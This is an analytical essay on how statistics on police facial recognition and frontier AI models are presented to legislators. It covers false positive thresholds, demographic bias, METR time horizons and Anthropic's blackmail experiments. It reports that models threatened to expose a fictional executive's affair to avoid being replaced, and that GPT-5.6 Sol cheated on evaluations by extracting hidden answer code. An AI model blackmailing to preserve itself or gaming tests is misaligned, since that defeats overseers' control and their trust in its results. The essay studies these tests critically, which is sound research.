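Philp then compared the cameras with ordinary stop and search. He said about 70 percent of searches find nothing, compared with a failure rate of 0.02 percent for facial recognition, and concluded that the cameras were 4,500 times less likely to lead to an improper stop. But the 70 percent is a share of the people stopped, while the 0.02 percent is a share of everyone scanned. In the Croydon figures from his letter, one alert in 30 was false. On that basis the cameras were wrong about 20 times less often than stop and search, which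 is still a strong argument for them.

Other MPs raised the caveats he had left out. John Whittingdale, who had called the debate, pointed out that the number of false positives depends on the threshold. Butler argued that nothing stops a police force from lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 to get more matches. Mansfield had not tested 0.5, but had found that lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.56 more than quadrupled the false positive rate.

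The wording became less precise again in the House of Lords on July 2, 2025. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, first told peers that the laboratory had found "no statistically significant difference" by gender or race, without mentioning a threshold. Lord Boateng then cited an American study, apparently NIST's, as showing that African and Asian women were 10 to 100 times more likely to be misidentified. He also described the 99 developers in it as potential problems, although they were the companies whose software NIST had tested. Hanson replied, within minutes of his first statement, that a "survey of the existing use of facial recognition technology" had estimated that there was "no discrepancy between gender and race" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The laboratory had tested one product, not surveyed the technology in use, and its failure to detect a significant difference did not show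 that there was none.

Fussey, who had observed the London trials, objected to how the Metropolitan Police used the result. In Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*, he called the seven false matches a "weak statistical basis" for universal claims. The force correctly said that the test had found no statistically significant bias at 0.6 or higher, but this doesn't answer Fussey's point that a test with only seven false matches would probably miss a bias. A better answer is that the police now usually set the threshold at 0.64, where Mansfield recorded no false matches, and that false alerts on London's streets have become very rare. The risk is therefore small for everyone, though not necessarily equal.

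### The search tool behind the Police National Database

Philp told MPs in the November 2024 debate that he would leave aside retrospective facial recognition, which is the more common use. According to the Home Office, officers run about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds around 19 million custody photos.

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (October 2025), the laboratory's report on the database's software, describes tests that used photos of 401 volunteers, including selfies and pictures from a police phone, and a test database of about 180,000 images. In 3,513 searches the volunteer was in the test database, and without a threshold the software ranked the right photo first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches the volunteer was absent, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive. The table shows how the results changed as the laboratory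 lowered the threshold.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | False positive rate, white people | False positive rate, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 raises the true positive rate by less than one percentage point and the false positive rate by 30 points. A reader who sees only the true positive column would think the threshold hardly matters.

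Averages for whole ethnic groups also hide large differences between men and women. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5 percent for Black people overall, but 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men. Among Asian people, the rate was higher for men (5.3 percent) than for women (3.0 percent). People in their twenties again had more false positives than any other age group.

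Raising the threshold to 0.90, the strictest setting, removed the false positives, but the software then found only 83 percent of the Black men who were in the database, compared with 99 percent of the Asian men. No threshold in the table makes both error rates equal across groups.

A false positive in a retrospective search may lead officers to investigate someone in the custody photo database for a crime they had nothing to do with. That person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the submitted photo, so the risk to each group depends on whom the police search for. Assuming that searches follow the pattern of arrests, the laboratory estimated that at a threshold of 0.70, white men would account for 69 percent of searches and 29 percent of wrong top candidates, while Black women would account for 1 percent of searches and 9 percent of wrong top candidates. These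 estimates are for a test database with equal numbers from each group, which the national database does not have.

### What "over 99%" leaves open

The Home Office published its summary with the laboratory's report on December 4, 2025. The summary included only one performance figure, a true positive rate of "over 99%" at the police's setting. It did not include the false positive rate or disclose the setting.

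In the table, the true positive rate was only 97.4 percent at a threshold of 0.85, so a setting that finds more than 99 percent is probably about 0.80 or lower. At 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was already 9.9 percent, and it was higher at every lower threshold in the table. The Home Office wrote that the software favored some groups over others only "in a limited set of circumstances". That phrase is defensible if it refers to searches for someone who isn't in the database, but it conflicts with the 99 percent figure if it refers to unusual settings.

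Without the exact threshold, the overall false positive rate at the police's setting is also unknown. In the test it could have been 2.7 percent, 32.6 percent, or some figure between or outside those two. The size of the racial gap is just as uncertain. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women "at certain settings". That is the ratio at 0.80. At 0.70 it falls to about five because the rate for white women rises to 14.9 percent, although the rate for Black women is also much higher than at 0.80. The hundredfold figure is also unreliable, because the laboratory's standard error for white people at 0.80 is as large as the rate itself, as it would be if only one volunteer had been affected.

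Even with the threshold, the test's rates do not apply directly to police work. The real database holds 19 million photos, about 100 times as many as the test database. By the scaling rule that Mansfield used for watchlists, a false positive rate of 0.2 percent in the test would become roughly 20 percent in the real database, if the mix of faces were the same. The volunteers' photos were also mostly sharp and well posed, while the police often submit images from security cameras. The laboratory warned that scores shift with image quality and that the threshold may need adjusting to match.

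### A month at a stricter setting

The police had already tried a higher threshold. According to documents seen by Wilding and Boffey, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the database search was more likely to suggest wrong matches for images of women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, ordered a threshold high enough to reduce the bias significantly. The share of searches that returned any potential match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

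The council acknowledged in its documents that the change had reduced the bias, but described a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The two percentages cannot be used to check that claim, because they count all searches that returned candidates, whether or not the right person was among them.

Suppose that the stricter setting was 0.90 and that police images were as clear as the laboratory's. If 14 percent of searches at that setting returned someone, the person sought was in the database in about 15 percent of searches. The looser setting would then have found the right person in 15 searches out of 100 rather than 14, and in another 41 it would have returned only the wrong people. On these assumptions, the stricter setting lost the police very few correct matches and kept many people off lists of possible suspects.

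The forces' complaint makes more sense if their images are poor. A blurred picture of the right person gets a lower score, so a strict threshold may remove many real matches as well as false ones. To find out which account is closer to the truth, the police would need to record how many candidates at each setting turned out to be the right person. Wilding and Boffey's documents include only the forces' report of no wrongful arrests from database searches by November 2025, which leaves out people whom officers questioned and let go.

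### Who knew, and when

The Home Office had some evidence of the problem before the laboratory's test. It updated the database's software in 2021, and its own tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches as before. Wilding and Boffey reported that those tests also found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups.

The department commissioned the laboratory's work in the winter of 2023, and by September 2024 police chiefs had its main finding, bias in the national database. MPs debated live facial recognition two months later without hearing about it. In July 2025, about ten months after police chiefs learned of the bias, Hanson told the Lords that existing use showed "no discrepancy". The documents don't show when ministers learned of the bias, or whether Hanson knew of it when he spoke.

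William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, seems to have learned of the findings at the same time as the public, when the Home Office published the report in December 2025. He said he had noted the report "with interest", called the episode a reminder that oversight requires timely publication, and asked the department to consider how regulators could receive prompt information about risks of bias. The APCC, the association of elected police and crime commissioners, was blunter than the Home Office, calling the finding a "concerning in-built bias".

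### From "settings" to "without bias"

The Home Office responded to the criticism by saying it had already bought a replacement from the French company Idemia. The laboratory had also tested the Idemia software, using the same volunteers and test database, in its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). At any threshold between 3052 and 3981 on Idemia's scale, the software found everyone who was in the database and suggested nobody when the person was absent. Because it made no errors in that range, its error rates did not differ between groups.

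Differences appeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2010, where the overall false positive rate was 5 percent, the rate was 8.2 percent for people in their twenties and 2.8 percent for those over 41. At a threshold of 7727, Idemia's software found 95.3 percent of Black men and 90.2 percent of Black women. It was still a clear improvement on Cognitec's, because it showed no significant ethnic difference in false positives even at an overall rate of 5 percent, while Cognitec's had shown large ethnic gaps at a lower rate.

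In its summary, the Home Office kept the essential condition that police could use the software at "settings at which there is no significant demographic variation". Within days, a spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new software "has no statistically significant bias", without limiting the claim to those settings. By November 4, 2026, in a release headed *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, the department's wording was "without bias", with no mention of settings or statistical significance.

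A perfect score on this test doesn't justify that phrase. If the laboratory ran as many searches for people who weren't in the database as it had with Cognitec's software, the Rule of 3 puts the upper limit for the false positive rate at about 1 in 1,300. That limit applies to a database a hundredth the size of the real one. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. If 2 percent of Black women were prone to false matches, a group of that size would have about a 30 percent chance of including none of them.

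The police also still choose the setting. The Home Office wrote that it would base its recommended settings on the laboratory's tests and other evidence, but that the police could consider changes "as a matter of operational policy". The council had used the same freedom in 2024 to restore a setting it knew to be biased.

### Two studies of the Essex cameras

Essex Police, which covers the county east of London, has used live facial recognition from Corsight since August 2024. It had promised to set the threshold "at 0.6 or above" to treat ethnic groups fairly, but did not say which product that threshold was for. A campaign group pointed out in Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* that the number came from Mansfield's test of NEC's software, which uses a different scale from Corsight's.

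Essex Police then commissioned two tests of its own system. The University of Cambridge's study, published on March 12, 2026, found that the cameras were significantly more likely to recognize Black people on the watchlist than people from other ethnic groups, and more likely to recognize men than women. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the study, told Computer Weekly that an offender who passed the Essex cameras was more likely to be identified if they were Black.

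This finding is the reverse of the usual complaint, that the software mistakes innocent people for someone else. The distinction was easy to miss in the news. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, began by reporting that the cameras were more likely to "target" Black people, which a reader could take to mean false alerts. A higher true positive rate for one group can still be unfair, because if equal numbers of Black and white offenders walk past a camera, the police will arrest more of the Black ones.

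The force paused its deployments and waited for the second study, from the National Physical Laboratory. At a threshold of 55, this study also found the highest true positive rate among Black men, at 94 percent, and the lowest among white men, at 86 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The first study therefore reported a bias and the second did not, although both found differences in the same direction. The nonsignificant gap of eight percentage points in the second study is not evidence against the significant gap in the first.

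The studies disagreed much more about how often the software recognizes people on the watchlist. The laboratory put the overall true positive rate at 89 percent. At the same threshold, Cambridge found that the software recognized just over half of them, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The laboratory had replayed Mansfield's footage, which was recorded on bright summer days in 2022 on streets outside Essex, and even there the rate varied from 84 to 93 percent with the place and date. The 89 percent figure may therefore not hold for the Essex cameras.

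Both the official summary and the force's account left out the least favorable result on false alerts. The laboratory had judged the software "not equitable" at a threshold of 50 with a watchlist of 18,000 photos. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* mentions that the laboratory considered thresholds of 63, 55 and 50, but gives findings only for 55 and 63. Essex Police (2026) wrote in *Live Facial Recognition* that neither study had found evidence that the software "disproportionately or excessively" misidentifies people. That is true at 55, where the laboratory recorded false alerts for only three volunteers, but not at 50.

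None of those three volunteers was white, and neither were any of the seven in Mansfield's test. Cognitec's software had also produced far more false positives for Black and Asian people. Each live test was too small to be conclusive, but the same pattern across three products is harder to dismiss. However, the tests are not independent, because they share volunteers and custody photos. A few of these people may simply have common-looking faces, although Idemia's software told them apart.

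In other respects the Essex document is among the better official accounts. It states that a single figure cannot explain accuracy, defines both error rates and describes what happens when an operator changes the threshold. It also reports that lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would have raised identifications by 1.7 percent and false alarms by 0.23 percent, and that Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, advised that this was not necessarily worthwhile. The force does not give the watchlist size for these figures, but an increase of 0.23 percentage points would at least double the false positive rate on any list the laboratory used.

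Essex Police kept the threshold at 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026. Biometric Update then reported the laboratory's false positive rate as "1 in 5,700 matches". The laboratory had measured one false positive in every 5,700 passes by people who were not on the watchlist.

### Officers' checks and the planned law

The Home Office relied heavily on human review, which the laboratory stated was outside the scope of its tests. In a database search, a trained operator compares the faces and an investigating officer then reviews any match. The Home Office argued that these checks could stop bias in the software from affecting an investigation. In the London trials that Fussey observed, officers had rejected many false matches but still stopped more people who were wrongly matched than correctly matched.

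In December 2025 the department asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter, with the support of the Forensic Science Regulator. It expected the inspection to begin before the end of March 2026 and left the inspectorate to decide when to publish its findings.

In the title of its November 2026 release, the Home Office promised stronger laws. In the 2024 debate, Philp had suggested that Parliament give ministers the power to make regulations, which they could update as the technology changed, instead of writing detailed rules into an act.

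Either kind of law would need a testable requirement. "Without bias" isn't testable, for the reason Mansfield gave MPs in 2023. Parliament could instead set a maximum false positive rate for the worst-affected group, as the laboratory did when it judged Corsight's software. It could also specify the database size and image quality. To enforce such a limit, a regulator would need to know which threshold the police are using and when they change it. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council both refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold for the national database.

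## Frontier-model capability scores before legislators, 2023 to 2026

Face-matching software does one job, so a laboratory can measure its error rate. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, can draft contracts, debug programs and answer chemistry questions, and nobody can test them on everything people will ask of them. Developers and evaluators therefore report how a model did on an exam or a set of sample tasks, and readers have to judge what the result implies about other work.

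### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated US bar exam with a score in the top 10 percent of test takers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400. An earlier model had scored 213, which put it at the 10th percentile, according to the Law Gazette.

A percentile depends on who else took the exam. Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, found that GPT-4's 90th-percentile figure was consistent with results from the February sitting in Illinois. Most law graduates take the exam in July, and many February test-takers have already failed once. Martínez also estimated the same score's percentile among other groups of test-takers.

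| Comparison group | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th | |
| July test takers | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time test takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. Compared with people who went on to become lawyers, it was about average overall and weak at essays. Martínez also questioned the score of 298. He could reproduce the multiple-choice part, but he found problems with the essay grading.

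The exam result reached the US Senate in July 2023, when Sag (2023), in *Testimony to U.S. Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Intellectual Property*, told senators that some language models "can pass the bar exam". He gave no percentile and did not mention that the exam was simulated, but his statement needed none of the corrections above. Each state sets its own pass mark, which does not depend on how other candidates score, and 298 is above the mark in every state that uses this exam. The percentile he left out was the misleading part of OpenAI's claim. A senator could still have inferred that a model able to pass the exam could do a lawyer's job, which the exam does not test even in people. Sag's argument was about copyright and did not depend on that inference.

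### A science quiz and "graduate-level reasoning"

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that non-specialists could not easily find the answers online. Each question has four options, so random guessing would average 25 percent.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from the university's institute for human-centered AI, uses GPQA as its example of a respected test that is used to support inflated claims. Companies test a model on difficult multiple-choice science questions and then describe it as capable of "reasoning", as in Anthropic's phrase "graduate-level reasoning capabilities", which the guide quotes. Stanford HAI advises policymakers to ask what the company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. A high GPQA score is good evidence that a model can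 answer such multiple-choice questions, but much weaker evidence that it can choose an experiment or notice that a question makes no sense.

Stanford HAI warned that officials were already basing regulation and funding decisions on such claims. Its summary does not name a bill or hearing where this happened, so GPQA's effect on legislation is unproven.

### How METR converts success into hours

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced a more intuitive measure called the time horizon in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human.

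METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks as fast as they can. METR defines the length of each task as the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and a program scores most of the results.

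Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. If t is the human time for a task, h the 50 percent horizon and k a number for the steepness of the curve, then

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^k

A model's 50 percent horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, at which the model is as likely to succeed as to fail. A higher success rate requires a shorter task. In February 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model, at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50 percent success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80 percent, about a fourteenth as long. Both figures come from one curve, whose slope parameter, k, is about 0.53. On the same curve, tasks with a 95 percent chance of success would take a person about three minutes.

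METR does not publish time horizons for very high success rates because it has too few tasks to estimate them. In a January 2026 list of the measure's limitations, one of its main authors estimated that a 99 percent horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, the same number the Rule of 3 gives (METR, 2026).

The name "time horizon" is easy to misunderstand, and METR has tried repeatedly to clarify it. The hours measure how difficult a task is, based on how long it takes people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always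 succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### An interval from 5 to 66 hours

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its estimate of Opus 4.6's 50 percent time horizon from 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, or from less than one eight-hour workday to more than eight.

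The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 could do most of METR's tasks, and few of the rest were long enough to show where it would start to fail. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. By April 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) was warning that "the most famous chart in AI might be obsolete soon".

The interval does not account for all of the uncertainty. About 15 percent of the tasks are public, so models may have seen them in training. When METR (2026) left those tasks out, most models' 50 percent horizons barely changed, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40 percent. METR attributed the drop to high scores on a few public research tasks and thought the scores were legitimate. It also estimated that correcting errors in the human times might cut the best models' horizons by 30 percent, though it could not rule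 out any cut from zero to 60 percent.

In June 2026, the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR treated cheating. The model exploited bugs in the test or broke a task's rules more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50 percent horizon in three ways.

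| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | |

The top of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, but based this on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

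Anyone citing this evaluation in a hearing would also need the caveat that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR wrote that it had not changed its conclusions as a result, but that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Harder tasks and a faster doubling

In November 2026, METR published results on a new set of tasks, many of them much longer than the old ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

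They also included work that a program cannot easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but on METR's coding and optimization tasks they usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them. The 27-hour figure therefore applies to the kind of work AI models do best.

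The doubling time is also missing a condition, the period it covers. METR's first paper gave about seven months for 2019 to early 2025. METR (2026) repeated the calculation with more tasks and again got 196 days for the whole period. Progress was faster in the later years, for which Metavert gives a doubling time of 129 days (interval 104 to 158). A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and a 3.6-month doubling time by about 10.

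Newsroom America mixed up the doubling periods. It told readers that METR's original chart had shown a doubling every four months, but the headline figure in 2025 was seven months.

### What the public and governments received

In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had measured the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, known as their time horizon, which is narrower than how good AI is overall. On the February curve for Opus 4.6, doubling the time horizon would raise the chance of success on a given task only from 50 to 59 percent, or from 80 to 85 percent.

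The seven-month doubling time was also out of date. In a progress report, METR (2025) had already noted that recent progress might be faster than the long-term trend. Doubling every seven months from one hour in March 2025 would give a horizon of about seven hours by November 2026, when METR measured up to 27 hours on its new tasks. Omitting this caveat made progress look slower, although people often suspect that missing caveats make AI look more capable than it is.

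The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gave a more careful version. According to its summary, AI agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. These times match METR's 80 percent horizons. METR's 50 percent horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models of late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes.

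The experts chose the stricter success rate, specified programming and wrote "some tasks", but they replaced the 80 percent figure with "reliably". A minister would probably not describe an employee who failed at one half-hour job in five as reliable. Writing "at an 80 percent success rate" instead would have added five words and let the minister decide whether that was reliable enough.

It is unclear how often METR's figures have come up in parliamentary hearings or influenced the wording of bills. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* has drawn wide attention, uses METR's trend to forecast when AI will automate programming. METR warned about such forecasts in its January list. The project's model has a setting for how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes. There is little data on this, and changing the setting can move the forecast date of the first fully automated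 programmer from 2028 to 2050. A legislator who hears only the date cannot know that it depends on this setting.

### Whose hours they are

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argued that METR's measure was beyond repair. Witkin objected first to the tasks. In METR's original set, 66 of 170 were single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. The longer ones rarely penalized a single mistake, and none required working with anyone else. METR had rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as penalties for a single mistake or the need to work with others, and no model it tested for the 2025 paper succeeded at more than 30 percent of the messier half. Witkin thought this should have been the headline result.

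Witkin's second objection concerned the engineers. METR had recruited them mostly through its staff's professional contacts, and he calculated that it had about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, so slower work earned more, and it gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task. The engineers also lacked background knowledge. When METR timed some of them on problems from its own software, the staff who maintained that software were 5 to 18 times as fast.

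For a 12-hour horizon, that ratio would mean that the model could complete, half the time, tasks that take an engineer who knows the code between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. METR accepts most of the premise, describing its times as those of a new hire or a freelancer and stating that they probably overestimate how long an expert would take. The comparison with a newcomer is therefore a caveat, just as a threshold is, because the number means something different without it. METR's choice is defensible because companies do hire freelancers, but the phrase "tasks that take humans 12 hours" doesn't specify which humans.

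Hourly pay seems a smaller problem than Witkin suggested, since his own evidence points to missing background knowledge as the main reason for slow work. Some of METR's other choices push the times down. It ignored failed attempts, although a person who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish. It also used the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts. The ordinary average would have been about 25 percent higher.

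### Whether the trend is safer than the points

METR's main defense is that the exact horizon of any one model matters little. The January list includes the remark "I really have no idea" about whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but it defends the long-run trend. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, so are all the horizons, and the doubling time stays the same.

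ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. Individual horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

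Witkin had anticipated the defense, arguing that the errors probably grow with the length of the task, because expertise saves little time on a one-minute job and a lot on a long one. For example, experts might be twice as fast as METR's engineers on one-hour tasks and eight times as fast on 16-hour tasks. A model whose horizon rose from one hour to 16 on METR's scale would then have risen from half an hour to two hours on the experts' scale. That is two doublings instead of four, so the true doubling time would be twice as long as the published one. Nobody has shown that the errors follow this pattern, but METR has acknowledged that most of its longer tasks had no human times. METR may also have assigned its stronger engineers to the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this related bias and asked METR for the data.

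Each doubling of a time horizon may also not represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore improves much less when its horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the fast growth in those years may reflect METR's scale more than improvement in the models, though the November results are well above that range.

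*How to game the METR plot* shows how much a single point can depend on a few tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first paper, succeeded at about 60 percent of tasks of one to two hours, yet its 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 competed.

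The trend is therefore good evidence that AI models have improved very quickly at software tasks, by any of the published estimates. It is less useful for predicting dates. In January 2026 METR's author still considered the long-run doubling time of six to seven months one of the paper's most important numbers, and used it to project a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If the horizon instead grows from 27 hours at the November rate, it will reach 167 hours in about September 2027.

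METR's time horizons may not apply to work inside a company. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated 80 percent horizons with AI developers' figures for their own work, and found them 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He had converted scores on an index of many benchmarks into METR's hours, so the mismatch is at least as much a reason to doubt that conversion as to doubt METR's measurements. OpenAI's figures still show a gap. In October 2026, its agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. METR's new tasks put the length at which the best public models succeed about half the time at up to 27 hours.

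### Success rates, thresholds and test populations

Reporting a single time horizon for a model requires choosing a success rate, much as reporting a single accuracy figure for facial recognition requires choosing a threshold. Each choice picks one point on a curve. The threshold police choose affects whom the system flags on the street, but reporting an 80 percent horizon instead of a 50 percent one doesn't change the model. Engineers can trade task length for reliability in Opus 4.6 only by giving it shorter tasks.

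A face-matching test also separates false positives from false negatives, whereas METR's curve counts only failures. It doesn't distinguish failures the user notices from those the user misses. An engineer loses some time when a program doesn't run, but may not discover a hidden fault until months after installing it. The nearest equivalent to a false positive rate would be the share of a model's finished-looking work that is wrong, and nobody can calculate that from a time horizon.

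The mix of tasks affects a capability score much as the test population affects an accuracy figure, and an average hides differences between tasks just as it hides differences in error rates between subgroups. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. OpenAI's overall figures for its research tasks combine a 79 percent success rate for monitoring training runs with a 25 percent rate for writing the code that serves models to users.

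A police force that knows a facial recognition system's true and false positive rates can calculate its precision on local streets once it estimates how many of the people walking past will be wanted. No similar formula converts a time horizon on METR's tasks into one for tax advice or nursing. A crowd is a definite set of people, but METR concedes that the range of tasks it samples from is not well defined.

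GPT-5.6 Sol also tried to find out how its answers would be marked, which face-matching software does not do, so METR had to decide what counted as a success before it could measure anything. Suppose a law imposed extra duties on the developer of any model with a 50 percent horizon above 24 hours. On METR's estimates, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt if cheating counted as failure, and covered if METR ignored the cheating or counted it as success.

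## Frontier-model misbehaviour rates before legislators, 2025 to 2026

Developers also test whether a model would deceive or harm people if it had a reason to. Testers write a fictional situation that gives the model a motive and an opportunity, run it many times, and count how often the model misbehaves. The percentage applies only to that situation, which testers often choose because something went wrong in it.

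### The executive's affair

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of such tests on 16 models from several developers. In the best-known test, the model handles email at a fictional company. It reads that an executive is having an extramarital affair and is about to replace it with another AI system. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model and counted how often it threatened to reveal the affair. The table gives four of the results, as reported in *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*.

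| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

In this version, the models faced both replacement and a conflict between their assigned goal and the company's plans, and misbehaviour rates for leading models ranged from 65 to 96 percent, according to VentureBeat. The rates were lower, but not zero, when the replacement shared the model's goal. The researchers had also closed off the harmless options. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, Anthropic wrote that models misbehaved "when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals". It added that the results did not show what was typical or likely in current use.

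In another variant, Claude Opus 4 was told to consider first whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it stated that it was being tested. This is evidence against the theory that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction, although what a model writes about its beliefs may not be what drives its behavior.

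Anthropic's later research partly revived that theory. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that Claude had treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories usually do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The AI in the blackmail scenario was called Alex.

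### What 96 percent is a share of

The blackmail rate is a share of runs in which the model had a secret to exploit, a reason to exploit it and no better option. To get from there to ordinary use, a reader would need another number:

share of sessions with blackmail = share of sessions that present such a situation × blackmail rate in that situation

The experiment measured only how often Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail within the test scenario, which was 96 percent of the time. Nobody has measured how often such situations arise, so this figure can't be converted into a rate across all sessions. If one session in a million resembled the scenario, Claude Opus 4 would have attempted blackmail in about one session in a million. Other situations might also lead to blackmail, which would add to that rate. The true frequency could therefore be higher or lower than any guess based on this scenario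 alone.

The press gave the number more prominence than the conditions. The headline of Nolan (2025), *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, limited the finding to cases in which a model's "goals or existence is threatened". That condition is real, but the wording suggests that any threat would be enough. "Up to" also made the highest of 16 results represent all of them.

### The story without the number

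The experiment reached Congress within a week, on June 25, 2025, when Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, described it to the House Select Committee on the CCP, which deals with competition with China. The official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows that he included most of the caveats. He told members that the company was fictional, that Anthropic had produced the behavior "in an extreme experimental situation", and that the behavior had not yet appeared in the real world.

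He did not give a rate. He said that Claude had attempted blackmail "in some scenarios" and that models from every major developer behaved similarly when tested. Members could reasonably have concluded that Claude did this occasionally, when it had done so 96 percent of the time in the main version of the test. Leaving out that figure kept anyone from mistaking it for how often Claude attempts blackmail in everyday use, but it also made the experimental result sound weaker than it was.

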